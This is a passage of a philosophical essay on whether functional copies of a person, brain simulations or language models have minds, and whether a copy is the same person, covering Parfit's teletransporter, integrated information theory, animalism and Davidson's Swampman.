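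In Hofstadter's dialogue "A Conversation with Einstein's Brain", included in *The Mind's I* (Hofstadter and Dennett, 1981), Achilles and the Tortoise discuss an enormous book with a page for every neuron in Einstein's brain. The numbers on each page specify when the neuron fires, which others it affects, and how the numbers themselves change with use. To ask Einstein a question, you convert the sounds into the firing of neurons connected to his ears. You then work through the book by hand, revising the numbers as you go, until you reach the neurons that control his mouth and throat, which you use to work out what he says. The book contains no stored replies, unlike a lookup table. At a minute a page, going through all 100 billion pages once would take about 190,000 years.

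Hofstadter's example of the Einstein book favours functionalism. Working through the book might be Einstein thinking, extremely slowly, although the book isn't thinking while it sits on a shelf. On this view, the medium matters only because it has to be able to support the process.

Chalmers connects these cases to an ordinary brain. We could replace Anna's neurons with tiny people instead of chips, then have each person take over more neurons, keeping written records of them, until one person with a great deal of paper does everything. He accepts that this system would have experiences if the causal organisation survives, though the person doing the paperwork wouldn't share them. To those who find this incredible, he replies that it is just as hard to see how a mass of neurons could produce experience, yet it does. His reply is a good reason to distrust our intuitions about the nation and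 the book, but it is not evidence that either has a mind.

Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, thinks the question is empirical, so we would have to build an accurate emulation of a brain and see what happens. But an accurate emulation of Anna would say it was conscious whether or not it was.

### A computer that imitates four units

In Hofstadter's book, the pages affect one another only through the reader, whereas neurons in a brain affect one another directly. According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, this kind of difference can determine whether a system is conscious.

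The theory begins with features that every experience is supposed to have, such as being a single whole, and looks for physical systems with matching features. The test for whether a system is a single whole is how much each way of cutting it into parts would reduce its power to affect itself. The cut that does the least damage determines the system's score, written φs. If some cut would make no difference, the score is zero and the system is several things rather than one. A set of units that scores higher than any overlapping set is called a complex. The theory identifies an experience with the structure of causes and effects inside a complex, and a second quantity, Φ, measures how much consciousness there is.

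Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, argue that the theory explains some puzzling facts about brains. For example, the cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex but isn't essential for consciousness, and its circuits are largely separate modules. The theory also led to a test that measures how complex the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is. The test is good at telling conscious patients from unconscious ones, although other theories can now explain its success too.

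In an earlier paper, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied the theory to two tiny systems. The target has four units, P, Q, R and S, each of which is either on or off, so it has sixteen possible states. The other system is a computer made of 117 units that simulates the target:

- four of its units hold the current states of P, Q, R and S
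- other units store the target's rules, which specify what follows each state
- a selecting circuit uses the current state and the rules to find the next state
- a clock then lets the next state replace the current one

The computer needs eight updates for each update of the target, but apart from that the two go through the same sequence of states forever.

The target forms a single complex, with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole has a Φ of zero and splits into 24 small complexes, each with a Φ of 6 or less. When the researchers simulated a different set of four units, the target's structure changed greatly but the computer's hardly changed. They argue that larger computers of this design would split in the same way, so a computer could simulate a person's behaviour, and possibly even her neurons, without having her experience. Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch make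 a similar point in *Consciousness* by noting that a computer simulation of a giant star doesn't bend space-time around the computer.

This conflicts with Chalmers's principle more directly than it might seem. If we look at the computer only once every eight updates, the four units that hold the current state seem to affect one another just as P, Q, R and S do, whatever state they start in. By Chalmers's standard, this looks like the same organisation. Marshall and colleagues reply that looking at the computer in coarser units doesn't help, because everything still has to pass through a few bottlenecks, and the units the theory counts as real causes aren't the ones doing the simulating. The disagreement is about whether an influence stays the same when it passes through a go-between. The star example doesn't settle this, because some simulations are real instances of what they simulate, as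 Aaronson argued about multiplication and a commenter under *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* about calculators.

The theory allows a silicon brain to be conscious. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), it would be conscious as we are if its causal structure were very similar to ours. A machine with a separate chip for each of Anna's neurons might therefore be conscious as she is, while a simulation of the same neurons on a laptop would not. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses gradual replacement to argue against the theory. If surgeons replaced Anna's neurons one at a time with simulations on a laptop, then on the theory her experience would have to disappear while she went on describing it, which raises the puzzle about the basketball game again.

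The main criticism is that nobody could test the theory's claims about such pairs. Engineers can "unfold" a system with feedback, in which later stages affect earlier ones, into a long chain of stages without feedback that gives the same outputs. Such a chain always has a φs of zero. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* accepts the consequence that an unconscious system could perform any behaviour of a conscious one. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, described pairs in which even the states of the whole systems correspond, like the four lamps and the two switches that kept the same count. As with Hoel's substitutes for language models, both systems give the same reports, so no experiment could show that only one is conscious.

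In reply, *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) argues that we should choose between theories by how well they explain consciousness in humans and then apply the best one to machines. This is reasonable, but it means that the result about the four units is a consequence of the theory and not evidence for it, since nobody has measured the consciousness of either system.

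The theory also implies that some very simple objects are conscious. Aaronson, in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, objects that a simple circuit for correcting errors in data would be far more conscious than any person if it were large enough. Tononi replied by accepting that a large grid of simple, connected units would be conscious. If we can't trust our intuitions about Block's nation, we can't simply rely on intuition to deny that the grid is conscious. But the functionalist at least has an argument that leads from Anna to the nation by small steps, and Anna's behaviour gives us some reason to think she is conscious.

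### Does a mind have to be alive?

Chalmers's surgeons need chips that can do a neuron's job, and Seth collects reasons to doubt that such chips are possible. Some neurons signal with nitric oxide, which passes freely through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. Some neurons seem to fire both to send signals and to protect themselves from a build-up of harmful by-products. The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao infer from such facts that a brain with silicon parts would work differently inside and would probably behave differently too. If Anna's behaviour changes as the chips go in, a change in her experience is not puzzling.

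But this doesn't refute Chalmers's principle, which is about what follows *if* two systems share an organisation. If no silicon system can share Anna's organisation, the principle may still be true but doesn't apply to silicon. It is also unclear how much of the chemistry a copy would need. A chip has no cell to keep healthy, so to play the neuron's part in the network, it only has to fire when the neuron would have fired, for whatever reason.

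Seth's own view, biological naturalism, is that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Part of his case relies on "mortal computation", an idea that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2022. Ordinary software is immortal because it can outlive any machine that runs it, but the hardware must use energy to keep correcting errors so that every 1 stays a 1. A mortal computation depends on the peculiarities of one piece of hardware and dies with it. In the 1990s, for example, Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on evolution to configure chips, and found that some of the results worked only at a certain room temperature. Seth argues that brains use too little energy to perform immortal computations, so if they compute at all, their computations are mortal and nobody could move them to a laptop.

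The argument gives a good reason to expect that copying a brain would be difficult and wasteful, but it is less clear that the argument has any bearing on experience. A large enough computer could simulate Thompson's chip, including its temperature. Seth grants that a computer might simulate a mortal computation like this, but replies that it would be performing a different computation and might not match exactly. An exact match can't matter much, since Anna's own brain is never exactly the same from one minute to the next. Chalmers and his critics were already arguing about whether a different computation with the same organisation would feel different.

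Other recent work tries to specify what computers lack. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) discusses Milinkovic and Aru's argument that brains combine separate events with continuous quantities such as flows of ions, and that nobody can separate the levels of a brain the way engineers separate software from hardware. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) holds that a subject must maintain its own boundary, as an organism does. On this view an AI has no such boundary, because it is continuous with its hardware and the power grid, and any line around it is one we have drawn.

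None of these features obviously requires living tissue. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine* says its criterion does not, in principle, depend on the material, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* notes that biological naturalism can itself be a kind of functionalism, if some other material could have the same causal powers. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* adds that a simulated process can differ physically from a biological one and still perform a similar function, so the physical difference alone doesn't show that biology is necessary. Much of the disagreement in 2025 and 2026 is therefore about which features of a brain a copy would need. Only a few participants think that no artificial copy could ever be good enough.

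### Reasoning and feeling

Most of these critics are arguing about experience, not thought. For Seth, intelligence is about what a system can do, and consciousness is about whether being that system feels like anything. He thinks either could in principle occur without the other. Findlay and colleagues likewise allow that a computer could do everything we do.

Our brains do a lot of work that we don't experience. For example, they work out where a sound is coming from, and we just hear it on the left. *Does neural computation feel like something?* asks why only some levels of the brain's computation feel like anything. Functionalists haven't yet agreed on an answer, but they need one to say which parts of Anna's organisation a copy must share to feel what she feels.

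The requirements for a copy to reason as she does are easier to state. A machine with her organisation at the level of neurons would recall what she recalls, draw the same inferences, and hesitate at the same points. If beliefs are defined by their causal roles, it would also believe what she believes. Searle would deny that it understood anything, but the usual reply to him applies here too.

Aaronson's solution to Newcomb's problem requires somebody inside the predictor who can wonder whether she is the simulated one. A copy that reasons as Anna does could at least go through the steps of that reasoning. The real Anna might notice that her tooth hurts and conclude that she can't be a simulation that feels nothing. The copy would reason the same way about its own tooth and reach the same conclusion, even if it felt nothing.

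## Are a person and an exact functional copy one person or two?

Even if Chalmers is right and the silicon Anna has a mind exactly like the original's, feelings included, she may still be a second person, just as two matching billiard balls are two balls. Philosophers usually discuss this question using an imaginary machine that Parfit described in *Reasons and Persons*.

### The teletransporter

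Parfit enters a cubicle on Earth and presses a green button. A scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell, then sends the information to Mars by radio. A replicator there builds an exactly similar brain and body out of new matter. About an hour after Parfit pressed the button, someone wakes up on Mars who remembers pressing it and feels that only a moment has passed.

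If a person survives through psychological continuity, and a radio signal is enough to preserve it, Parfit has travelled to Mars. If a person has to keep the same body to survive, Parfit is dead and the man on Mars is a new person. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, reports that most of the students and friends he asked would refuse to use the machine. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, thinks the machine's name is misleading, because to teleport something is to carry it somewhere. Parfit's machine works more like a fax, which prints a duplicate at the other end and leaves the original where it was.

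In Parfit's second story, set years after the first, he presses the teletransporter's button and nothing seems to happen. An attendant hands him a card about the new scanner, which records people without destroying them. Parfit then learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and that he will die within days. He talks over an intercom to his replica on Mars, who already knows that Parfit is dying and tries to console him. The replica promises to finish his book and look after his children.

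Most people would say that the man on Earth is Parfit and that he is about to die. But the machine made both replicas in the same way, from the same kind of information, so if the second isn't Parfit, we need a reason to think the first was.

### Two copies and one original

The philosopher Bernard Williams had already found the underlying problem in the 1950s. He imagined a man called Charles who claims to remember the life of Guy Fawkes. In the passage that Futility Closet's *Guy Incognito* (2011) reprints, Charles's claims fit everything historians know about Fawkes, and some explain facts that had puzzled them. This match isn't enough to show that Fawkes has come back to life in Charles's body, because the same thing could happen to Charles's brother Robert at the same time. The brothers can't both be Fawkes, since he would then be in two places at once, and neither has the better claim.

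The argument works for any copying process. Suppose the machine destroys Anna and makes two replicas, M on Mars and L on the Moon. Let "=" stand for numerical identity.

1. M = Anna.
2. L = Anna.
3. Therefore M = L.

The third line follows because identity is symmetric (if L is Anna, then Anna is L) and transitive (if M is Anna and Anna is L, then M is L). But if M and L were one person, whatever was true of M would be true of L. M can break her leg on Mars while L goes dancing on the Moon, so they are two people. At least one of the first two lines is therefore false, though we can't tell which from any fact about either woman.

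A person and a copy can be two people even if their minds don't differ. Walker points out that replicas who wake at the same instant in identical rooms have had no chance to diverge. They are still in different rooms. For the same reason, if Newcomb's predictor simulated Anna twice, the two simulated women couldn't both be her. Aaronson's comparison with Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens therefore doesn't hold for copies in general.

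Williams used the duplication problem to argue that personal identity depends on the body, since passing on a person's memories doesn't duplicate their body. But *Physical and psychological fission* (1999), a set of lecture notes, asks whether a body could be split into two working halves. Simpler living things already divide, and *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) gives the examples of single organisms that split and a fertilised egg that becomes identical twins. The problem affects any theory that allows one thing to have two equally good successors, so it isn't a reason to reject psychological theories in particular.

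### Dead on Mars because of the Moon

The simplest repair is to rule out survival through branching. On this view, Anna survives as a later person only if exactly one later person is psychologically continuous with her. She survives if the machine makes one replica and dies if it makes two.

This avoids the contradiction, but it makes M's identity depend on what happens on the Moon. M could know everything about her body, her mind and how the machine on Mars made her, without knowing whether she was Anna. Before the scan, Anna would have a selfish reason to pay someone to smash the replicator on the Moon. Olson (2002), in *What does Functionalism Tell Us about Personal Identity?*, remarks that almost nobody finds it easy to believe that you survive if one person inherits your mind but not if two do. He thinks we could at best accept this view reluctantly, for the sake of a theory.

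Under a subtler rule that Robert Nozick proposed in 1981, Anna is whichever later person continues her most closely, provided that person continues her closely enough and nobody else does so equally well. By this rule, the replica in Parfit's first story is Parfit because he has no rival. In the second story, the man who walks out of the cubicle is Parfit and the replica isn't, because the man has Parfit's body as well as his mind.

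Nozick illustrated the rule with the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who fled the Nazis. Suppose three members keep meeting in Istanbul, believing all the others are dead. They reasonably think they are now the Vienna Circle. After the war they learn that nine members had been meeting in America, so the Istanbul group was only an offshoot. This seems fine for a club, since its members can largely decide what counts as the same club. It is harder to accept that a rival a woman had never heard of could make her wrong about whether she had ever met her own mother.

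The rule also gives no winner between M and L. Walker says we could have the replicas draw numbers from a hat and declare the winner the original, but nobody would take the result seriously. Nozick answers that in a tie neither is Anna, which brings back the problem with the Moon.

### Two people all along

David Lewis proposed in 1976 that there were two people before the scan. On this view, a person is a whole life made up of stages, and M's and L's lives share every stage up to the scan and then separate. The name "Anna" referred to two people whom nobody could yet tell apart. M is one of them and L is the other, which removes the contradiction.

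The obvious objection is that only one woman walked into the cubicle. Lewis replied that we don't always count by strict identity. If two roads merge for a mile, a pedestrian who crosses there crosses only one road, and we count one woman in the cubicle in the same way. But how many people were actually there still depends on what the machine does later. The two also can't have separate wishes while they share a brain. If Anna hopes to live to a hundred, and M dies tomorrow while L reaches a hundred and one, it is hard to say whose hope came true.

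On a related account, the stage view, a person is a single momentary stage, and "I will be on Mars" is true if a suitably related later stage is on Mars. Before the scan, Anna can truly say that she will be on Mars and also that she will be on the Moon, though no one will ever be in both places. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend* reports that the philosopher David Wallace considers Lewis's account and the stage view the two candidates for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which everybody branches constantly. The stage view makes sense of these future-tense statements, but it implies that the person who wakes up is strictly never the person who pressed the button or, on an ordinary night, the person who fell asleep.

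Michael Cerullo and Keith Wiley defend branching identity, the view that Anna continues as both women. *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* argues that if the scanner left her unharmed, her stream of consciousness would divide into two. Many people assume instead that it would stay in her old brain while a new stream began in the copy. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, add that the possibility of making a second copy doesn't count against scanning in particular, since some ways of replacing a brain piece by piece could also leave the original intact.

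A relation that holds between Anna and M, and between Anna and L, but not between M and L, isn't numerical identity, even if treating both successors alike seems fair. It is more like a mother's relation to her two daughters. Critics of branching identity say that it describes these cases no better than Parfit's theory, which doesn't call the relation identity. Wiley and Koene partly allow for this by separating identity from survival and taking seriously the possibility that a person might lose her identity and still survive.

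### The play and the manuscript

Walker answers by distinguishing types from tokens. Shakespeare's handwritten *Hamlet* is lost, but the play survives because other tokens of it exist. In the same way, Walker argues, the teletransporter destroys one token of Anna and makes two more, M and L, while the type continues. M and L are one person if we count types and two if we count tokens. We get a contradiction only if we switch between ways of counting partway through.

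This explains some common mixed feelings about replicas. Walker thinks people refuse to use the teletransporter because they would lose their token and save only a few weeks on a spaceship. He then imagines that aliens who can see the future tell you that you will have a massive stroke tonight, which will destroy many of your memories and dull your mind. They can make a replica of you without the faulty arteries, but only one of the two bodies may survive. Most people he asked preferred the replica. He stipulates that the choice is purely selfish, so they can't be choosing the replica just to spare their families.

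Goldwater argues for a related conclusion, that uploading could preserve a person only if persons were abstract, like novels. He compares a novelist, who doesn't care which copy of her book survives, with a painter, who wouldn't be satisfied with a perfect copy if someone burned the canvas. Goldwater doesn't claim that persons are abstract, and he notes that the leading theories of personal identity, including the psychological ones, treat them as particular things, like paintings.

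The comparison with books is hard to apply to the man whose heart is failing because, unlike a novel, he can be afraid, and what he fears will happen to a token. It may comfort him that the type will go on living on Mars, but he will still die on Thursday. A type of person also needs limits. It must be broad enough to include Anna at eight and at fifty, and it isn't clear how to make it that broad without also including someone who merely resembles her.

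### The animal in the chair

Olson's paper defends a simpler answer, that we may just be human animals. An animal begins as an embryo with no mind and may end its life in a vegetative state, so it doesn't need psychological continuity to persist. Nor is psychological continuity enough. If surgeons moved Anna's cerebrum (the part of the brain that does most of her thinking) into another head, they would move an organ from one animal to another, as in a liver transplant. If Anna is an animal, the woman on Mars isn't Anna, no matter how many replicas the machine makes or what happens to the original.

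The best argument for this view starts with the human animal sitting in Anna's chair. It has her brain and her education. If it can think, and Anna is something else, then two thinkers are sitting in the chair, and Anna can't tell which of them she is. If it can't think, we need to explain why not, since it is healthy and has a working human brain.

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker accepted that the animal can't think, and used functionalism to argue for this. On his account, hunger tends to combine with the hungry person's own beliefs about food to make that same person eat. So whoever later acts on Anna's hunger in the normal way must be Anna, even if her cerebrum has been moved to another body. No animal moves with the cerebrum, so what was hungry can't have been an animal.

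Olson replies that if surgeons gave each half of Anna's cerebrum to a different body, both recipients could act on her hunger. By Shoemaker's reasoning, both would be Anna, which is impossible. His rule must therefore have exceptions, and moving a whole cerebrum might be another one. Olson adds that parallel reasoning about mass would imply that nothing with a mass can think. He concludes that functionalism tells us little, if anything, about personal identity. That seems right, because functionalism describes how hunger is related to belief and eating but doesn't settle whether the one who eats is the one who was hungry.

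Animalism has trouble with the transplant itself, because most people think Anna would go wherever her cerebrum went. They also choose the replica over the stroke. An animalist can answer that these responses show what people care about, which need not be identity. Parfit came to a similar conclusion, though he started from a psychological view of identity.

### Does it matter whether she is Anna?

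Parfit also considers a person whose brain halves are transplanted into two new bodies, and supposes that each half can support the person's whole mind. If only one transplant had worked, he thinks, the person would have survived. If both work, the person can't be both of the resulting people, and there is no reason to identify the person with one rather than the other, so the person is neither. Yet each of the two has everything that a single survivor would have had. Parfit infers that what we have reason to care about is psychological continuity and connectedness, which he calls relation R. Unlike identity, relation R can hold between one person and two successors.

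He can then agree that M and L are two people and that neither is Anna, but still deny that Anna has lost anything important. Holden Karnofsky, in *What counts as death?*, goes further. He thinks that a new person replaces him at every moment, and that he cares about his future selves for much the same reasons he cares about friends and loved ones. On this view, if someone made several copies of him, he would be all of them in one sense and none in another.

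Parfit's argument is logically the strongest of the answers, because it doesn't require anyone to be two people or to have been two people all along. But it is hard to accept emotionally, because it implies that the man with the failing heart should think dying while his replica lives on is about as good as ordinary survival. According to Walker, even Parfit admitted he still had some doubt about whether he would survive teletransportation.

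### What will she see next?

This leaves open whether Anna should expect to see Mars or nothing at all when she presses the button. Some defenders of uploading think she should expect to see Mars, just as she expects to see the next room when she walks through a door.

The defenders ask us to suppose that the room on Mars looks exactly like the cubicle. Anna's brain goes through the same states as it would have if she had stayed on Earth, so she can't tell whether the machine has worked until she opens the door. If somebody else wakes up on Mars, then something outside the brain must make her somebody else. The defenders compare this to adding blank frames to a film, which the audience would notice but which would make no difference to the characters. They think the causal history of Anna's brain can't end her stream of experience without changing the brain itself, any more than a distant,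 unrelated object could.

If there are two replicas, they say, Anna should anticipate both experiences. They mean that one woman will see Mars and another will see the Moon, not that one woman will see both at once. Each will remember pressing the button.

Critics object that this explains only how things will seem to the replicas afterwards. Anna wants to know whether her own experience will continue, and M's memories of having been Anna don't show that it will. The man still standing in the cubicle remembers everything his replica remembers from before the scan, but he hasn't seen Mars. If the attendant offered to destroy him on the grounds that he had already arrived, he would be right to refuse. Defenders can reply that he should have expected both outcomes beforehand, and that one of the two men was bound to find himself still on Earth.

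Other critics think that "both" really means "either", so Anna still doesn't know which of the two she will experience. The defenders' best reply is to ask what fact she is missing, since she knows that there will be two women, where each will be, and what each will remember. Gäb (2023), in *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, thinks that there is a further fact. He imagines linking two people's brains so that one has exactly the same thoughts and sensations as the other. When they see a flower, there are still two experiences, each with its own quality of "mineness". Gäb thinks that an upload's experiences would definitely either be his or not be his, but that nobody knows what would make the difference. This describes the worry well, but an upload would feel the same mineness whether or not it was Gäb, so the feeling can't show whether the upload is him.

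A better objection is that there is an ordinary physical difference between the door and the teletransporter. The same organism walks through the door, whereas the scanner destroys one organism and the replicator builds another. If Anna is her brain, destroying it kills her, and explaining why doesn't require a ghost or soul. The comparison with the purple hat works only if this kind of physical continuity doesn't matter, and an animalist thinks it does.

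The defenders' argument may also prove too much. If no further fact makes a future experience Anna's, we can ask why she should anticipate M's breakfast and not Ben's. The natural answer is that M remembers being Anna and shares her character. But memory and character come in degrees, and it is hard to understand how Anna could be only partly right to expect that she will see anything.

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "should". Suppose that someone will copy Anna next week, after which one woman will take a physics exam and the other a chemistry exam. If Anna wants both women to pass, she should study both subjects. This is a practical sense of "should", and it doesn't require her to decide who is who. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) separates the two questions more formally, proposing a rule for how likely each next experience is. The rule treats all physical copies of a person's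 present state alike, but the paper says this doesn't imply that an uploaded copy is numerically the same person.

### One pain or two?

We can also count experiences instead of people. Nick Bostrom asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences, which he calls Duplication, or share a single one, which he calls Unification. Answering this wouldn't settle whether there is one person or two, since one person might conceivably have two identical experiences at once.

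Bostrom defends Duplication partly on moral grounds. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no pain to the world, so the pain would be no reason not to copy it. The universe may be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain probably occurs somewhere. If Unification were true, nothing we did could then cause any new pain or pleasure.

These arguments might seem to infer a fact from what would be convenient for ethics, though Bostrom suggests that such practical consequences may be part of what we mean by saying there are two experiences. His argument about evidence is harder to dismiss. Radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers will wrongly measure 3.1 degrees. We trust our own reading because accurate readings are far more common. But if exactly similar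 experiences count only once, however often they occur, there may be as many experiences of the wrong reading as of the right one.

He then asks when one mind becomes two. Imagine a computer that runs a conscious mind, and turn it into two computers like this:

1. Draw an imaginary line down the middle of every wire and component.
2. Put insulation along the line.
3. Pull the two halves apart.

Bostrom thinks the second mind arises when the insulation goes in, because the line changes nothing and the last step only moves apart two machines that already work separately. Before the insulation, if something blocked one half of a wire, the current could flow around it through the other half. Afterwards, each half would respond separately to its own inputs. The insulation need not change anything that actually happens in the computer, but it changes what *would* happen, which is also what mattered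 with the bucket of water that seemed to count.

If we insulate the computer a little at a time, only parts of the experience are duplicated at first. Bostrom also considers a computer whose components are slightly random but happen to work correctly on one occasion. The more random the components are, the less clear it is that the computer is running the program. He suggests that such a machine might produce a fraction of a mind, such as 0.85 of one. A person with 0.85 of a pain would feel exactly what a person with a whole pain feels, so it is hard to know what the number means. Bostrom finds this puzzling too, but points out that unreliable computers raise the problem even if nobody copies anything.

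In *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, Pruss (2004) argues that functionalists can't answer "two". Pruss imagines a brain and an exact duplicate that runs in step with it far away, then pairs each part of the first brain with the matching part of the second and treats each pair as one part. A pair is in a certain state when both of its members are, and it counts as broken if their states ever differ. The pairs affect one another just as the parts of a single brain do. So if the right organisation is enough for a mind, the pairs make up a third mind.

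The natural reply is that the pairs don't form a real system, because the two brains don't interact. Pruss responds by tying the brains' inputs together, so that both always receive the same signals, and tying their outputs together too. In another version, a guard watches each pair and will blow everything up if its members ever disagree. They never disagree, so the guards never act, and it is hard to believe that the guards' presence could create a new thinker. Functionalists could say instead that there is only one mind. But the two brains might diverge tomorrow, and if both were the same mind today, Williams's problem arises again.

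Chalmers's conditions for running a program don't obviously exclude the pairs, since changing both members of a pair together has the right effects on the other pairs. A functionalist could add a rule that a single mind can't consist of two halves that would each carry on without the other. Integrated information theory has a similar rule, which excludes the combined system because a cut between the two brains would make no difference to either. Functionalists need such a rule anyway to explain why Anna and Ben don't together make a third person in their office. Pruss has shown that the standard theory lacks this rule, which is a weaker result than his conclusion that functionalists should give up the theory. His argument also assumes, as he acknowledges, that every part of the brain is deterministic.

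### Programs that already have copies

Computer programs can already be copied exactly, and a company can run one language model in thousands of conversations at once. Researchers who ask whether such systems have minds disagree about what to count as one mind. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, consider three candidates but don't choose between them. The first is an instance, the model as it runs in one conversation. The second is a stretch of a conversation in which the model keeps to one persona, a stable character such as the helpful assistant. The third is the persona across every conversation with that model, so that one mind could talk to thousands of people at once and believe different things in different conversations. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, reports that Douglas and colleagues distinguish six ways to draw the boundary of an AI system's self, including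 its weights (the numbers it learned in training), a single instance, and its character. Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, count in two ways, much as Walker does. On their account, two systems that have the same memories, beliefs and goals, and use them in the same way, share one "functional self", but each system is a separate candidate for having welfare.

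## Does a copy need to descend from the original, and is descent enough?

Thousands of running copies of a language model resemble one another because a company copied the same file, and the replica on Mars resembles Anna because a scanner recorded her. This shared origin may be part of what makes them copies. But likeness and descent can occur separately, since a perfect likeness could in principle arise by accident, and something can come from Anna without being much like her.

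Let us say that something descends from Anna if a chain of causes, running forward in time, leads from her to it and carries over what she was like. (Her children descend from her in the family sense, but very little of her mind reaches them that way.) Something matches Anna if it has a mind like the one she has now, at fifty. That gives four cases:

| | Descends from Anna | Doesn't descend from Anna |
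|---|---|---|
| Matches her | The replica on Mars | An exact double that lightning makes by chance |
| Doesn't match her | Anna at ninety, after losing her memory | Ben |

Almost everyone would call the replica a copy, whether or not they think it is Anna, and nobody would call Ben one. People disagree about the double and the old woman.

### Memories and their causes

Anna remembers falling off a pier when she was nine. For this to be a real memory, she must have fallen off the pier. In *Persons and Their Pasts*, Shoemaker (1970) adds that what she saw and felt at the time must have caused the memory, a condition he admits is controversial.

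Parfit has an example that shows why accuracy isn't enough for memory. A fall knocks a climber unconscious, and his companion later tells him what she shouted just before he fell. Years afterwards he seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, and he has the words right. But people never remember the last moments before such a blow, so the words must come from her account, and he isn't really remembering the shout.

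To find out how much the causal condition contributes, Shoemaker takes it away. He imagines people with quasi-memories that only have to correspond to something somebody once experienced. One of them might have an accurate quasi-memory of shouting that Johnson should be impeached, and be wrong in thinking that he was the one who shouted. If he seemed to remember doing it in New York, he couldn't be sure of that either, because there may be a city exactly like New York somewhere else in the universe. (With ordinary memories we can ignore this possibility, since we know that nobody we talk to has been there.)

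Without the causal condition, a person couldn't rely on a quasi-memory of a stone rolling down a hill. One person might have seen a stone roll down the top half of a hill, and another person, far away, might have seen a different stone roll down the bottom half of a different hill. Someone could have a quasi-memory of both, one after the other, although no stone rolled all the way down. Restoring the causal condition makes quasi-memories more informative, because a causal chain from the event to the person presumably has to pass through space and time.

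Parfit puts a similar condition on psychological continuity and describes three versions of it:

- **Narrow:** memories and character must carry over by their normal cause, which includes the survival of the brain.
- **Wide:** any reliable cause will do.
- **Widest:** any cause will do.

The teletransporter doesn't satisfy the narrow version, but it satisfies the other two. A teletransporter that scrambled 999 of every 1,000 passengers and happened to copy Anna correctly would satisfy only the widest. Parfit sees no need to choose between the versions. He compares the question to whether a blind person who receives artificial eyes can see. If seeing requires the normal cause, she can't see, but what she has is just as good as seeing.

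### A man made by lightning

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a duplicate that does not descend from the original, in a passage Ruth Millikan quotes in *On Swampkinds*. Davidson is standing in a swamp when lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, Swampman, goes home and seems to recognise Davidson's friends and write philosophy articles, and nobody notices anything wrong.

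Swampman fails even the widest version of Parfit's psychological criterion. Lightning caused his apparent memories, but Parfit counts an apparent memory only if it depends causally on the experience it seems to be about, and nothing in Swampman depends on anything Davidson experienced.

Davidson argued that Swampman can't recognise anybody, because "it never cognized anything in the first place". He also couldn't see how Swampman could mean anything by his words or have any thoughts. There is a good argument for this. Suppose a distant planet has a man exactly like Ben. When Anna thinks "Ben will be late", she is thinking about the man in her office, because he is the one she has known for twenty years. Now suppose lightning makes a double of Anna, who immediately thinks "Ben will be late". The double has met neither man, and nothing in her head makes the thought about one rather than the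 other. So she isn't thinking about our Ben in the way Anna is, and it is doubtful that she is having the same thought.

If this is right, two systems can go through the same steps and still think different things. That would count against the claim that a perfect predictor has Anna's kind of mind, if the predictor had no connection with the people and places in her life. But functionalists don't have to accept this view. If pain is simply the state that injury *tends* to cause, Swampman can be in pain as soon as he exists, because an injury would cause that state in him just as it would in Davidson. A functionalist who agrees with Davidson has to include a state's actual past in its causal role, as well as its tendencies.

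Some philosophers do so because of a theory called teleosemantics. On this theory, what a mental state is about depends on its job, which comes from evolution and learning, much as the heart's job is to pump because pumping is how hearts survived. Swampman's heart pumps, but neither it nor his beliefs have such a history. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes an informal survey in which this case was the main reason sympathetic colleagues did not accept the theory. They thought it wildly implausible that Swampman's mental states could be about nothing.

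*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* tries to reconcile the two sides. It keeps a condition on history, but the condition concerns why a structure *continues* to be present, so Swampman might meet it fairly soon. If he finds the fridge every evening and would otherwise starve, the parts of his brain that lead him there are soon still present because they keep him fed.

Once the double has spent a morning in the office with Ben, she can think about him as well as any new colleague could. But she will never remember the twenty years before that morning. Her apparent memories of those years are accurate only by luck, and if she found out how she came to exist, she would have no reason to trust them.

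A similar dispute is about whether a single memory keeps its content when surgeons move it into another person's brain. Marya Schechtman holds that a memory's content depends partly on the rest of the person's psychology, so some of it will be lost in the move. *Further thoughts on memory* replies that content depends on the person's relations to their physical and social surroundings. Schechtman's worry wouldn't apply to a copy of Anna's whole mind, since all her other memories would be copied too. The view that content depends on surroundings is a bigger problem for the double, at least until she has interacted with the world for a while.

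### Can an experience depend on the past?

We might also wonder whether Swampman can feel pain. In *Physicalism, consciousness and history*, Pruss (2024) notes that many physicalists, who hold that the mind is wholly physical, think he has no conscious states. Some of them think consciousness requires an earlier life, and others think it requires a long evolutionary history. Pruss argues that probably all physicalists should accept that conscious states consist partly in facts about the past.

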